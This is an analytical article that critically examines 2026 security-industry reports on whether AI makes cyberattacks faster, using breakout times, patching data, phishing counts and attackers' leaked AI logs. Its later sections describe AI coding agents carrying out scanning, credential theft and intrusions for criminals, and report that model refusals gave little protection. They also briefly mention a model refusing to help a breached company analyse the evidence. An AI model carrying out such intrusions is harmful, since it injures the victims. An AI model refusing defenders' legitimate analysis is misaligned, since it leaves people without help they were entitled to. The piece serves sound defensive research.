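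Criminal activity that CrowdStrike calls "cloud-conscious" rose by 171%. The term roughly means that attackers understand cloud services and exploit their features, but CrowdStrike gives neither a precise definition nor the underlying counts. THE Journal warns against comparing the 171% with the 136% in last year's report, which covered all cloud intrusions and measured half a year against a full year. Criminals have more reason to attack cloud accounts as companies move money and data there.

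Monthly attempts at device-code phishing rose fifteenfold in six months. In these attacks, the victim types a code from the attacker into a genuine Microsoft login page, which signs the attacker in, the way a viewer signs a television in to a streaming service. State-backed groups had been doing this since at least February 2025. CrowdStrike links the jump to criminals' adoption of new phishing services, chiefly EvilTokens and Kali365, which supply the technique ready-made. Such services can multiply attempts from a low base whether or not their users have AI, and the count doesn't measure how many attempts succeeded.

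### Breakout time since 2017

Breakout time, the time an attacker takes to move from the first compromised machine to a second, is the best long-run measure of attackers' speed. CrowdStrike introduced it with an average of 1 hour 58 minutes for 2017. TechTarget reports that the average rose to 4 hours 37 minutes in 2018. Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* (2021) gives the figures for the next two years, and the Global Threat Report gives those for later years.

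| Year | Average breakout time | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 hour 58 minutes | |
| 2018 | 4 hours 37 minutes | +135% |
| 2019 | About 9 hours | About +95% |
| 2020 | 4 hours 28 minutes | About −50% |
| 2021 | 98 minutes | −63% |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

(CrowdStrike describes the last change as a 65% increase in speed. This is the same change seen the other way round, since 48 divided by 29 is about 1.65.)

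The 2018 average in the table isn't directly comparable with the later figures, because it covers all kinds of attackers, while the figures from 2021 onwards cover only criminals. The mix of attackers can change the average a great deal. In CrowdStrike's breakdown for 2018, Russian state groups averaged under 19 minutes and Iranian ones over five hours. Even without AI, the Russian groups were faster in 2018 than the average criminal was in 2025.

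The figures are easier to compare from 2021 onward, and they were already falling then. The drop from 98 to 84 minutes happened almost entirely before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The much larger drop between 2019 and 2021 came even earlier, though some of it may reflect the change in which attackers CrowdStrike counted.

The average fell faster in 2025. Between 2021 and 2024 it fell by about 21% a year, and at that pace it would have reached 38 minutes in 2025 instead of 29. This break from the trend is evidence for an AI effect of at most nine minutes, and even that is generous, because a trend based on four data points is shaky and other things also changed in 2025. AI could also have contributed to the steadier fall in 2023 and 2024, but its effect can't be separated in this series from whatever was already making attackers faster.

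Better defence could also lower the average. The average includes only attackers who move to a second machine, so if defenders catch slow intruders before they move, only the quick ones are counted. CrowdStrike says that in a February 2026 intrusion, its hunters noticed a stolen login after four minutes and the customer had removed the attacker after 19. That attacker was after files in online services and may never have needed a second machine, but removing a slower intruder that early would keep them out of the average. It is unknown how much of the fall better defence explains.

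Breakout times also vary widely around the average. The fastest in 2025 was 27 seconds, which suggests a script or a very well-rehearsed routine. A growing number of very fast breakouts could pull the average down while the typical time changed less. A median would be less affected by these cases, but CrowdStrike doesn't give one.

A different company's data also point to faster attacks. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* (2026) covers Unit 42's review of more than 750 incidents from 2025, in which the time attackers took to steal data fell to 72 minutes from 285 the year before. This figure can't be combined with the earlier one, which measures the time attackers took to reach a second machine, but together they make it more likely that the speed-up is real. The article attributes the speed-up to AI but doesn't compare attacks that used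 AI with attacks that didn't.

### What Dataminr adds

Dataminr's two headline figures are the breakout time, which it took from CrowdStrike, and the patching time, which it took from Verizon. Dataminr (2026) names neither source in its official summary.

Dataminr also presents the rise in patching time from 32 to 43 days as something that happened in the first half of 2026, the period its report covers. According to Hive Security, Verizon was comparing one year with the previous one. The 29 minutes is CrowdStrike's average for 2025, so it doesn't describe that half-year either.

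Dataminr's own data, from monitoring more than a million public sources, mostly measure volume. Millares reports that detections of phishing campaigns rose by 23% to 318,000, while detections of malware families fell by 25% in the second half of 2025. Miller-Osborn is fairly restrained about AI's role and writes that the threat "predates any single model release".

### Why patching takes longer

Verizon's 43-day median measures the time until a fix is fully in place. Dataminr doesn't specify when the count starts, which could change the figure by days or weeks because a flaw may become public, receive a patch and appear on an official list of exploited flaws on three different dates.

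The 43-day median probably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, which leaves out the worst cases. Hive Security reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. If three-quarters of the flaws were still open, a median over all of them could hardly be as low as 43 days.

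The median organisation also faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than the year before, according to another figure from Verizon's report, cited in the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. If this figure covers the same flaws as the two percentages, an organisation that had 100 to fix the year before would then have had 150, and would have fixed 39 instead of 38. On these rough numbers, organisations patched about as many flaws as before but left more unfixed.

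Software makers and researchers published 48,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, up 20%, and had published 43,000 in 2026 by the time of the report, up 62%, according to CrowdStrike figures reported by Expert Insights. Searches like NOVA probably explain part of the 2026 rise, but they can't explain much of the slower patching in 2025, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview and NOVA both came later.

### Eleven days against four

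Dataminr compares the two figures and concludes that no team can "out-patch a 30-minute breakout window". But breakout time starts only once attackers are inside, so even an organisation that patches within an hour would have 29 minutes, on average, to stop an intruder who got in with a stolen password.

To see how much attackers' and defenders' speed each matter, it makes more sense to put them on the same clock. Suppose a flaw and its fix become public on day 0. The organisation is exposed from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day it installs the fix:

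days exposed = day of patching − day of first exploit

The result is zero if the patch comes first. Verizon's two medians can serve as the days of patching, assuming they are counted from day 0. This example assumes that attackers used to need five days and now need one.

| Exploit ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5 | Day 32 | 27 |
| Day 1 | Day 32 | 31 |
| Day 5 | Day 43 | 38 |
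| Day 1 | Day 43 | 42 |

Faster attacks add four days of exposure and slower patching adds 11, which is almost three-quarters of the 15 extra days in the last row. Even an attacker who went from five days to zero would add only five. For an organisation with typical patching times, most of the added exposure would therefore come from its own delays.

The result changes for organisations that patch quickly. An organisation that always installs fixes by day 3 would be safe from an attacker who needs five days but exposed for two days to an attacker who needs one. Some days of exposure are also more dangerous than others. If attacks come in a burst just after an exploit appears, as they did with React2Shell, there could be more attempts in the four early days than in the 11 late ones.

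AI might therefore do more harm by adding to the patching queue than by helping attackers write exploits faster. The 2025 figures don't show this happening, but the growth in published flaws in 2026 makes it plausible.

### Recorded Future's count of exploited flaws

Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) provides an outside check on both reports. The company, which sells threat intelligence, identified 215 vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting in the first half of 2026, up 34% from 161 a year earlier. It counts each vulnerability once, regardless of how many attacks used it.

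Attackers look much slower in its figures than in CrowdStrike's. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first report or detection of its exploitation was 31 days. The mean was 564 days, because attackers keep returning to very old flaws. Fifty-three of the 215 flaws dated from before 2025, including 17 from 2020 or earlier.

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
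| Before publication | 23 | 11% |
| On the day of publication | 20 | 9% |
| Within the next seven days | 38 | 18% |
| Later | 134 | 62% |

The two companies can both be right. CrowdStrike's 88% covers only flaws with a public proof of concept, and Recorded Future found public exploits for 66 of its 215 flaws (31%), so the 88% applies to a minority of exploited flaws, though probably an important one. CrowdStrike also measures time from the release of the proof of concept, which may come long after the flaw becomes public, and it may be counting individual attacks, which would give popular new flaws more weight. Recorded Future's dates may be too late, since an attack can go unnoticed for weeks.

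Neither company shows that the interval has become shorter. Recorded Future gives no 2025 median to compare with its 31 days. The rise from 161 to 215 exploited flaws doesn't measure speed, and at about 34% it is smaller than the 62% rise in published flaws that CrowdStrike counted. So far, attackers don't seem to be exploiting new flaws as fast as people are finding them, though they may catch up, since they often go back to old ones.

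Recorded Future judges that AI was "mostly additive to established intrusion tradecraft" in this period. Its data on what attackers do after breaking in fit that judgment well. In one campaign, attackers used the same six tools with thirteen different flaws, the oldest from 2016. CrowdStrike writes that attackers' behaviour inside a network remains largely unchanged. Both companies expect AI to shorten the time defenders have, and they may well be right.

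### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Meyers makes the strongest claim that AI is responsible for faster attacks. In the press release for CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report, he calls breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed" and says AI is compressing the time between intent and execution. The report doesn't divide breakout times by whether the attacker used AI.

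CrowdStrike also reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025. As worded, this counts attacks by groups that use AI somewhere in their work, whether or not they used it in a given attack. Most groups that adopted AI attacked more often than in 2024. AI may have saved them time, but busy and growing groups may also be more likely to try new tools, and CrowdStrike is more likely to notice their AI use. Telling these explanations apart would require the growth in attacks by similar groups that didn't adopt AI, which the report doesn't give.

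The case that AI speeds up attackers is more convincing for single tasks. CrowdStrike's analysts found a ransomware group they call PUNK SPIDER using scripts written by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from backup software. The analysts think moderately resourced groups like this one benefit most from AI. PUNK SPIDER carried out 198 intrusions in 2025, up 134%, making it the most active ransomware group CrowdStrike tracked. Nobody has measured how much time the scripts saved, though they plausibly helped. CrowdStrike also notes that less skilled attackers often make mistakes with AI's output because they can't recognise its errors, which would slow them down.

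Attackers have probably become faster, and AI has probably helped some of them, but no one has traced any of the 19-minute fall in breakout time in 2025 to AI. CrowdStrike's analysts recognise AI-written scripts in some intrusions, and the company may already have the records to compare breakout times in those cases with times in the same groups' other attacks. Publishing that comparison could help show how much AI contributed.

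## Investigations into how attackers get in

The roundup's other conclusion, that attackers still use methods defenders know, is based largely on counts from Cisco Talos, BeyondTrust and Trustmi. Talos counted break-ins its staff had investigated, BeyondTrust counted its own research projects, and Trustmi counted attempted frauds. Talos's count is therefore the best evidence of the three on how attackers get in, although it covers few cases.

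### Phishing in the cases Cisco Talos investigated

In the second quarter of 2026, attackers got in through phishing in more than half of the cases where Cisco Talos could determine the entry route, up from 35% the quarter before. Other routes included flaws in internet-facing software and drive-by compromise, where a victim picks up malware by visiting a website.

Many of the phishing attacks also got round multi-factor authentication, the second check that companies often require at login, such as a prompt on the user's phone. Some attackers sent prompts until the user approved one to make them stop. Talos found abuse of authentication in 65% of its cases, again up from 35%, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. In the first-quarter review (Cisco Talos, 2026), the 35% covered weaknesses in multi-factor authentication, including at companies that had never fully switched it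 on.

Attackers have used these methods for years and keep changing the details. One group put QR codes inside PDF attachments, which email filters that read only text will miss. This is an example of attackers' innovation, as Talos says, but the review's author, Lexi DiScola, says in the Cisco Talos podcast episode *Q2 Talos IR Trends* (2026) that it came from one case.

A stolen mailbox also helps an attacker phish the next victim. In another case, attackers took over an employee's account and soon sent more than 6,600 phishing and spam emails from it. Turner (2025), in *What Cybersecurity Trends Are Emerging in 2025?*, reports that compromised accounts featured in 75% of Talos's phishing cases in the second quarter of 2025. An email from a colleague's real address is convincing even if it is poorly written, so AI helps less with this kind of attack.

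The roundup also says that attackers used legitimate remote-management software more often, but Talos gives no count to support an increase. It describes how the ransomware group Sinobi used a modified copy of MeshAgent, and how another, Warlock, installed Zoho Assist, which lets an administrator control a machine when nobody is logged in. Talos hadn't previously seen reports of these groups using these tools, but it had already recorded attackers using MeshAgent and a similar tool, AnyDesk, in the first quarter. This is decent evidence that attackers are still using familiar methods, since an attacker who can install a ready-made tool has little need to write malware, with or without AI.

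### How a few cases can move the share

Talos doesn't publish its number of first-quarter cases, but it was probably close to 17. Talos traced 35% of cases to phishing, 24% to valid accounts (real logins used by attackers) and 18% to flaws in internet-facing software. Seventeen is the smallest caseload that produces all three percentages, with six, four and three cases. Talos's table of techniques has similar estimated counts of five, four and three, plus three drive-by compromises.

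If the second quarter also had 17 cases with a known entry route, "more than half" could mean nine, only three more than before. If phishing's real share was the same 44% in both quarters (15 cases out of 34), chance alone would produce a gap of three or more cases nearly 40% of the time. The second quarter was probably busier, because the percentages Talos gives for the victims' industries are only possible with at least 29 cases in total. The extra cases would make phishing's share only slightly less subject to chance.

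Missing records can also raise phishing's share. Talos found inadequate logs in 42% of second-quarter cases, up from 18%, and in several it couldn't establish how the attacker got in. If 10 of 25 cases began with phishing and investigators can determine the route in all of them, phishing's share is 40%. If missing logs hide the route in six of the other 15, the share rises to 10 out of 19, or 53%, with no extra phishing. An effect like this is plausible because a phishing email may sit in a mailbox for months, while some victims kept security logs on their central login servers for only a few hours.

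Earlier quarters had swings of the same size. Phishing fell from 50% of cases to 33% between the first and second quarters of 2025, according to Turner. Attacks on internet-facing software then became the most common method, reaching 62% in the third quarter, mostly because of ToolShell, a set of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software. Their share fell to just under 40% in the fourth quarter, according to Cisco Talos, and to 18% by early 2026. Talos thinks emergency patches and better detection probably explain the decline in ToolShell attacks.

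The latest figure for phishing is therefore roughly the same as at the start of 2025. Talos's cases support the claim that phishing remains one of the main ways attackers get in, but there are too few cases to show that it is growing.

However, Microsoft's much larger counts of detected phishing emails fell by 8%, from about 8.3 billion in the first quarter (Microsoft, 2026) to about 7.6 billion in the second (Microsoft, 2026). In March, Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing tools, and emails linked to the service fell by 92%. But Tycoon2FA accounted for only about 15 million emails a month in late 2025, so its decline explains very little of the total fall.

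Microsoft counts emails sent, while Talos counts break-ins serious enough for the victim to call for help, so both trends can be real. Still, the fall in emails doesn't fit well with the idea that AI is increasing the number of attacks, at least by email in the first half of 2026. Some attackers may have moved to other channels. Malicious calls over Microsoft Teams rose by roughly 80% over the same period, though to only about 10,000 attempts a week.

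### What BeyondTrust counts as an investigation

According to BeyondTrust, 75% of projects at Phantom Labs, the research team it set up in 2025, involved identity or privilege, meaning who can log in and what they are allowed to do once inside. It is unclear how many projects the figure covers. Lagonsin applies it to more than 400 investigations. Security Buzz applies it only to completed investigations and describes the 400 as research ideas, 31 of which the lab had turned into published articles and findings. Neither gives the number of completed investigations.

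The lab chose its own topics, and a larger number of investigations wouldn't make up for that. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported around the lab's launch that the team's recent work included guest accounts with excessive privileges, stolen login sessions and a framework called Paths to Privilege. A team with those interests will find identity problems in most of its work.

About half of the lab's projects in the index concerned the security of AI systems. The 75% does not measure how many attacks involve identity, just as that share does not measure how many involve AI.

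The breakdown by root cause has the same limitation. Exposed credentials and other secrets are the most common cause, at 18%, followed by risky relationships between accounts (11%), excessive privileges (11%) and misconfigured identity systems (10%). The list also includes lateral movement (6%), although attackers move between machines after getting in. These percentages describe the weaknesses that skilled researchers found where they looked, which can help defenders decide what to check.

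In one of Talos's first-quarter cases, someone had accidentally published an access token for a company's code repositories on a public website, where it stayed for months. An extortion group that Talos identifies as Crimson Collective used the token to get in. The group searched thousands of repositories for more secrets with a free tool popular among security staff, and from there reached the company's cloud storage. It needed no new vulnerability, and Talos doesn't mention AI in its account of the case.

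The index also covers familiar types of flaw that Phantom Labs found in two AI products, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore. The Codex flaw was a command injection, in which a program runs part of its input as a command. The AgentCore flaw allowed inherited permissions to expand into wider access to an account.

The cases from Sophos and Talos are better evidence of what share of real break-ins involve identity. Their figures, 67% and 65%, are close to BeyondTrust's, so BeyondTrust's general point may be right even though its number can't establish it.

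### Trustmi's count of invoice fraud

Trustmi sells software that checks companies' payments before the money leaves. In the first half of 2026 it counted 597 attempted payment frauds, about five times as many as the 119 it counted a year earlier. SecurityInfoWatch reports that about 255 of them were of a type Trustmi calls Ghost Executive. The fraudster adds a senior manager's approval to a forged email conversation or document, so that an employee in accounts thinks the manager has already agreed to the payment. The most common single pattern, with 193 cases, combined a forged conversation with a fake invoice.

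Trustmi hasn't published customer numbers for the two periods, but its business appears to have grown. In March 2026 it announced strong adoption by large companies and a workforce 51% larger than a year earlier, according to Financial IT's *Trustmi Expands AI-Driven Platform to Stop Payment Fraud Before Money Moves* (2026). It also said that customers often discover fraud within days of installing the software, so new customers can add to the count quickly. If the number of customers doubled, attempts per customer rose about 2.5-fold rather than fivefold. Customer growth could explain the whole increase only if the number of customers had also risen fivefold, which seems unlikely.

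The count could also rise because the software has access to more data. Trustmi connected its product to Mimecast, an email security service, and to more than 30 finance and security systems. It also found about 97 frauds that used false deadlines, a pattern it describes as virtually absent from its data a year earlier. Fraudsters have long marked fake bills "past due", so some of that increase may come from changes in what Trustmi could detect or chose to label.

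In Microsoft's data for the second quarter, fake invoices became much less common in business email compromise, in which an attacker poses as a boss, colleague or supplier to get money or information. Requests to pay an invoice fell by 67% in May and a further 77% in June, a drop of 92% over the two months. By June they made up less than 0.4% of the business email compromise messages Microsoft tracked.

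The two companies measure different stages of the fraud, which may explain the disagreement. Microsoft sorts these attacks by the first email, and about nine in ten begin with something like "Are you at your desk?" An invoice may follow only after the victim replies. Trustmi's software looks for the invoice when someone is about to pay it. Its count may be accurate for its customers but unrepresentative of other organizations.

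A few large campaigns can also distort counts like these. Between 3 and 5 August, the week of Black Hat, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails that closely matched the Ghost Executive pattern. Each appeared to come from an executive at the recipient's company approving a payment of nearly $50,000. Below the approval, each email contained a fake invoice from the software company ServiceNow and a forged exchange between the two companies' executives. The sender had registered the lookalike web addresses only days before. If every email counted as an attack, one campaign of this size would far outnumber all the other attacks in six months of Trustmi's data.

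Trustmi seems mostly to have assumed that AI was involved. It lists "AI executive impersonation" as a common variation but doesn't explain how it recognised the AI. Its sophistication grades don't show whether AI was used, since people can forge a convincing email conversation with an ordinary word processor.

Microsoft's evidence for AI in the August campaign comes from the code behind the email template, which had long explanatory comments, neatly labelled sections and a very uniform structure, all common in AI-generated code. Microsoft adds that these signs don't establish how much of the content AI produced. An attacker could have asked a chatbot for the template once and then used an ordinary script to fill in the companies' details a million times.

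Scripts can personalise messages at scale without AI. On 1 June, Microsoft saw a fraudster reach more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours, inserting a different executive's name for each target. Microsoft attributes the scale to scripted messages and a commercial bulk-email service, and doesn't mention AI.

### The route in and the tool behind it

The victim's records often show that an attack began with phishing. But the attacker drafted the email on another computer, and its text may look the same whether a chatbot or a fluent writer produced it. To find out which, investigators need records from the attacker's side, such as the prompt logs that Cisco Talos analysed in a separate study.

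Investigators can occasionally identify the AI tool an attacker used. In the first quarter, Cisco Talos investigated a phishing campaign against public administration in which the attackers had built a fake Outlook login page with Softr, an AI service for making web applications. Talos had never before documented a specific AI tool in a phishing campaign. Based on its records of internet traffic, it judged with moderate confidence that criminals had been using Softr since May 2023, and increasingly often. The quarterly statistics count the case only as phishing.

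The percentage of break-ins by each entry route can also stay the same when AI has a large effect. Suppose attackers break into ten companies by phishing and ten by exploiting flaws, and AI then doubles both numbers. Phishing still accounts for half of the break-ins, but there are now 40 victims instead of 20. Phishing can therefore remain the most common way in even if AI has greatly changed how attackers do it, and researchers need to examine the emails to find out whether it has.

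Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda looked for AI-generated text in malicious emails from early 2022 to April 2025. According to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, they trained a detector using spam from before the release of ChatGPT, when people wrote nearly all of it, and then applied it to later emails. They estimated that by April 2025, AI was generating at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages.

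The 14% matters more here because business email compromise is closer to the attacks that Talos and Trustmi count, while most spam is unwanted advertising or crude fraud that never leads to a break-in. Both numbers have probably risen since then. They also depend on a detector that relies on writing style, so an email that a person wrote and a chatbot polished may count as AI-generated. And they cover only emails that Barracuda had identified as malicious, not those its filters missed.

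Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-generated emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors. Attackers also seemed to be testing different wordings of the same message to see which got past filters and drew more clicks. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the quality of their emails and hadn't changed their strategies. This directly supports the roundup's view that AI assists familiar methods, at least up to spring 2025.

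Better writing may not make phishing emails much more effective. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 7,700 participants and a comparison group, which the August releases lack. The researchers' system searched the web for information about the owner of each email address and had a language model write a message tailored to them. Participants clicked on these messages almost three times as often as on generic phishing emails. The advantage was about the same whether a person or a language model had written the generic emails, which suggests that the gain came from the personal details.

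Attackers could always research a target and write a personal message, which is called spear phishing, but it took time. The experiment shows that AI can do this automatically and at very low cost. It compared the AI's emails with generic ones, so it doesn't show that AI writes tailored emails better than a skilled person. Even after someone clicks, a company's other defences may still stop the attack.

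Attackers don't seem to have sent highly personalised phishing emails on a large scale, at least among the emails that people report. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared 6,000 phishing emails reported since September 2023 to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, with emails that language models wrote from targets' public social media posts. About two-thirds of the reported emails counted as spear phishing, but only 8.6% of those met the study's standard for personalisation, compared with at least 75% of the AI-written emails.

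The researchers used language models to grade the emails. Two people checked the models' sorting of 200 emails into spear phishing and other phishing, and agreed with 99% of the decisions. The sample is a bigger source of uncertainty, because people report the phishing they recognise, and a well-tailored email is harder to recognise. The real share of personalised attacks could therefore be higher. The researchers also acknowledge that attackers may have used AI for some of the reported emails. If they did, they mostly used it to write the same generic messages as before.

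## What attackers' own AI logs show

An attacker's own computer often shows whether they used AI, while victims' records rarely do. AI coding tools save the user's requests, instruction files and settings on the machine where they run. An attacker who leaves that machine open to the internet exposes what they asked the AI to do.

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses a collection of AI logs for Cisco Talos. The logs come from attackers' machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and Talos could read them because the attackers had exposed them by mistake. Biasini calls the collection "significant" but doesn't say how many logs or attackers it covers, so the study can't show how common any particular use of AI is among attackers.

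Talos had 64 AI sessions for one person and, for another, two very long ones in which the AI took more than 4,200 actions. For a third person it had no conversations, only instruction files, the finished tools and their output.

Talos read the cases and sorted them into three groups. In the first, people used AI to write malicious software, and in the second, they used it to expand criminal operations such as fraud. In the third, they used it to look for vulnerabilities, often to earn bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws.

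Some people in the third group may not be attackers. One had instruction files listing the systems that a real bounty programme allowed testers to examine, and had collected more than 40 findings with evidence for each. Talos thought this person was probably a legitimate researcher. Others had little experience and let the AI write and submit their reports, which Talos expects to be of low value.

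### Three operations in the logs

One person planned to send real messages to tens of millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The AI wrote most of the software and maintained the servers, sometimes on instructions as short as "u do it". The system worked badly. Its messages failed a standard check of the sender's identity throughout the recorded period, Gmail began to limit them, and the delivery statistics were inconsistent. The AI spent much of the sessions fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. It later drafted a four-message campaign to promote a mobile game, but there is no evidence in the logs that anyone sent it.

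A second attacker, probably a French speaker, used AI to turn public research on React2Shell, the website-software flaw from December 2025, into a system that looked for vulnerable servers and copied secrets from them, such as passwords and access keys. The code was repetitive, mislabelled vulnerabilities and had features that didn't work as described. The target list had 9,180 servers, and the output contained data from 54 of them, or 0.6%. Scanning takes little effort, so an attacker can profit even from a success rate this low.

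In the third case, a Turkish speaker mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The attacker could log in to 814 copies of a file-sharing program, most of which still had the default password, and had up to 582 miners connected at once. Payments reached the attacker's account, making this the only one of the three operations with recorded earnings. AI's role is also the least clear of the three. The attacker used AI throughout their servers, for example to repair a login system, but Talos found nothing in the conversations that directly linked AI to the mining tools. An investigator who saw only that the attacker had AI tools might have counted this as an AI-enabled attack.

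### Novices and experts

Talos's main finding is that how much people get out of AI depends largely on their existing skill. Novices got tools that technically worked but did little, and they couldn't improve them. Experts got far more out of AI, and according to Axios, they benefited from uses such as automated searches for zero-days, while novices struggled to get beyond building their tools.

One of the more capable attackers was a Spanish speaker who set up a permanent AI agent with its own memory and working methods. The agent attacked small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, and in at least one case it copied a database with more than 1,300 users. Talos also describes a toolkit called Hephaestus, in which more than a dozen specialised agents can carry out a break-in unattended. Its operators compromised a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia. By contrast,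 a fairly junior security tester had an AI try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked.

Talos judged people's skill from the same files that showed their results, which weakens the finding. Someone whose tools keep breaking looks like a novice partly for that reason. A fairer test would measure skill separately, for example by looking at what the same people had managed before they had AI.

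The ratings of individuals are also more informative than the division into novices and experts. Talos rated the person with the mailing list intermediate to advanced at running email systems and the other two intermediate as operators. It rated all three lower as software developers, between novice and intermediate, and the AI supplied much of their programming. Axios mentions only the React2Shell attacker's weak programming skills, which makes the case sound more like a beginner's success than it was.

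A second set of logs suggests that real beginners can also do damage. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who took over someone's server and used it to attack others. The server's owner copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine and gave the copy to the researchers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, covers what appears to be the same case, in which a novice breached 14 companies. AI agents did most of the work, and the attacker left "gaping holes" in it.

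The claim that AI lets anyone attack holds up fairly well in a weaker form, that people who can't program well can now attack large numbers of badly protected systems. But in Talos's cases, the victims had often left a known flaw unpatched or a default password in place. People with modest skills could attack such systems before AI, using tools that others had written. Nobody has compared beginners who use AI with beginners who don't, so it is unclear how many of these break-ins depended on AI. It is also unclear how many novices tried and failed, since they would have left less evidence.

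### Refusals and the companies' replies

Talos found that the models' refusals gave little protection on any of the platforms it studied. Axios's story on the study includes no reply from an AI company, but IT Brew (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that its models had refused requests that were "clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application".

The two accounts are compatible because much of what attackers ask for also has legitimate uses. Companies hire testers to break into their systems, and the testers need the same kind of help. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Biasini said it was hard "to see a path forward" that supports such work and keeps criminals out. Stricter refusals also hinder defenders. Cisco Talos reported that when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was broken into in July 2026, the company's main AI model refused to analyse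 the evidence.

Anthropic has tried to separate attackers from security professionals. Its most capable models now block some requests as they arrive, such as those for ransomware, and security professionals can apply to a verification programme for help with work that attackers also do. The company announced both measures with an analysis of accounts it had banned, but did not say how many harmful requests still get through.

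### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts too, but these were the ones it had enough detail on. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue, producing 13,873 observations. They published the results in an interactive tool, the LLM ATT&CK Navigator.

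| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving to other machines in a network | 6.5% |

Attackers mostly used Claude to prepare for attacks. The 67.3% of accounts in the "developing malware" category may include many that didn't produce a new virus, because the category also covers custom scripts and automated account management.

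The last row shows that only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for the step that breakout time measures. If attackers used other models in the same way, live help from AI probably explains little of the fall in breakout time in 2025. AI could still have contributed through scripts that attackers wrote with it beforehand.

CrowdStrike, by contrast, most often saw AI-written commands that attackers ran after breaking in. It monitors victims' machines, so it can't see attackers preparing. Anthropic can see the preparation but may never learn whether the attacker used the result.

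Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the attacker posed, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or potential harm. Because the points are added, someone who builds working malware but never uses it can still score highly, so a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

Technical skill predicted the rest of the score only weakly. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in skill account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other components.

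The apparent conflict with Talos may arise because the two studies measured different things. Talos looked at how well people's tools worked, which the score captures only in part. Anthropic's sample also includes only people whose activity was notable enough to get them banned and detailed enough to classify. It probably leaves out beginners who achieved nothing, which would make skill look less important than it is.

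The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines had an average risk score of 56.4, the highest for any technique, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The researchers conclude that hands-on use inside a victim's network is the best marker of a dangerous attacker. The scoring method may account for part of the gap, because it also assigns risk to individual techniques.

The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may be getting more out of AI, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. But the median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common uses stayed roughly the same. Attackers shifted slightly towards work inside networks, as searches for a victim's user accounts rose by 8.9% and the development of attack tools fell by 12%.

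All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories, but the researchers point out that ATT&CK has no category for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. The most dangerous attacker in the sample scored the full 100 and used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. This attacker differed in how much of the operation the AI carried out by itself, which a count of techniques doesn't measure.

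### Case reports from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) goes further than Talos on skill, arguing that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored groups and individuals. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeated the claim in its headline. The report's cases date from December 2025 to August 2026. They aren't typical, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones it had found.

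The best example supporting the claim is a French-speaking activist who worked alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14 of them. The activist also used Claude to build a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement, filled it with tens of millions of stolen records and put it on the dark web. This would plausibly have taken a team in the past.

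Attackers who work alone aren't necessarily unskilled, and several of the other attackers had training. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that searched for zero-days around the clock were computing undergraduates. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations. Another case involved suspected Russian state spies. These cases are good evidence that AI lets a few capable people do the work of many, which fits what Talos found, but they are much weaker evidence about people who start with no skills.

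Anthropic agrees with the August roundup about methods. It writes that "the attacks themselves are familiar" and lists stolen credentials, unpatched devices, exposed services and phishing. The activist did use a previously undocumented flaw in the publishing software WordPress to get into at least four sites, but exploiting a flaw in a public website is one of the oldest methods of attack.

Anthropic argues that the change is in how much time and effort attacks take, and points to break-ins that took two to three hours and individuals who handled dozens of victims at once. It defines the benefit of AI as the extra harm compared with an attack without AI but, like the August releases, has no comparison group.

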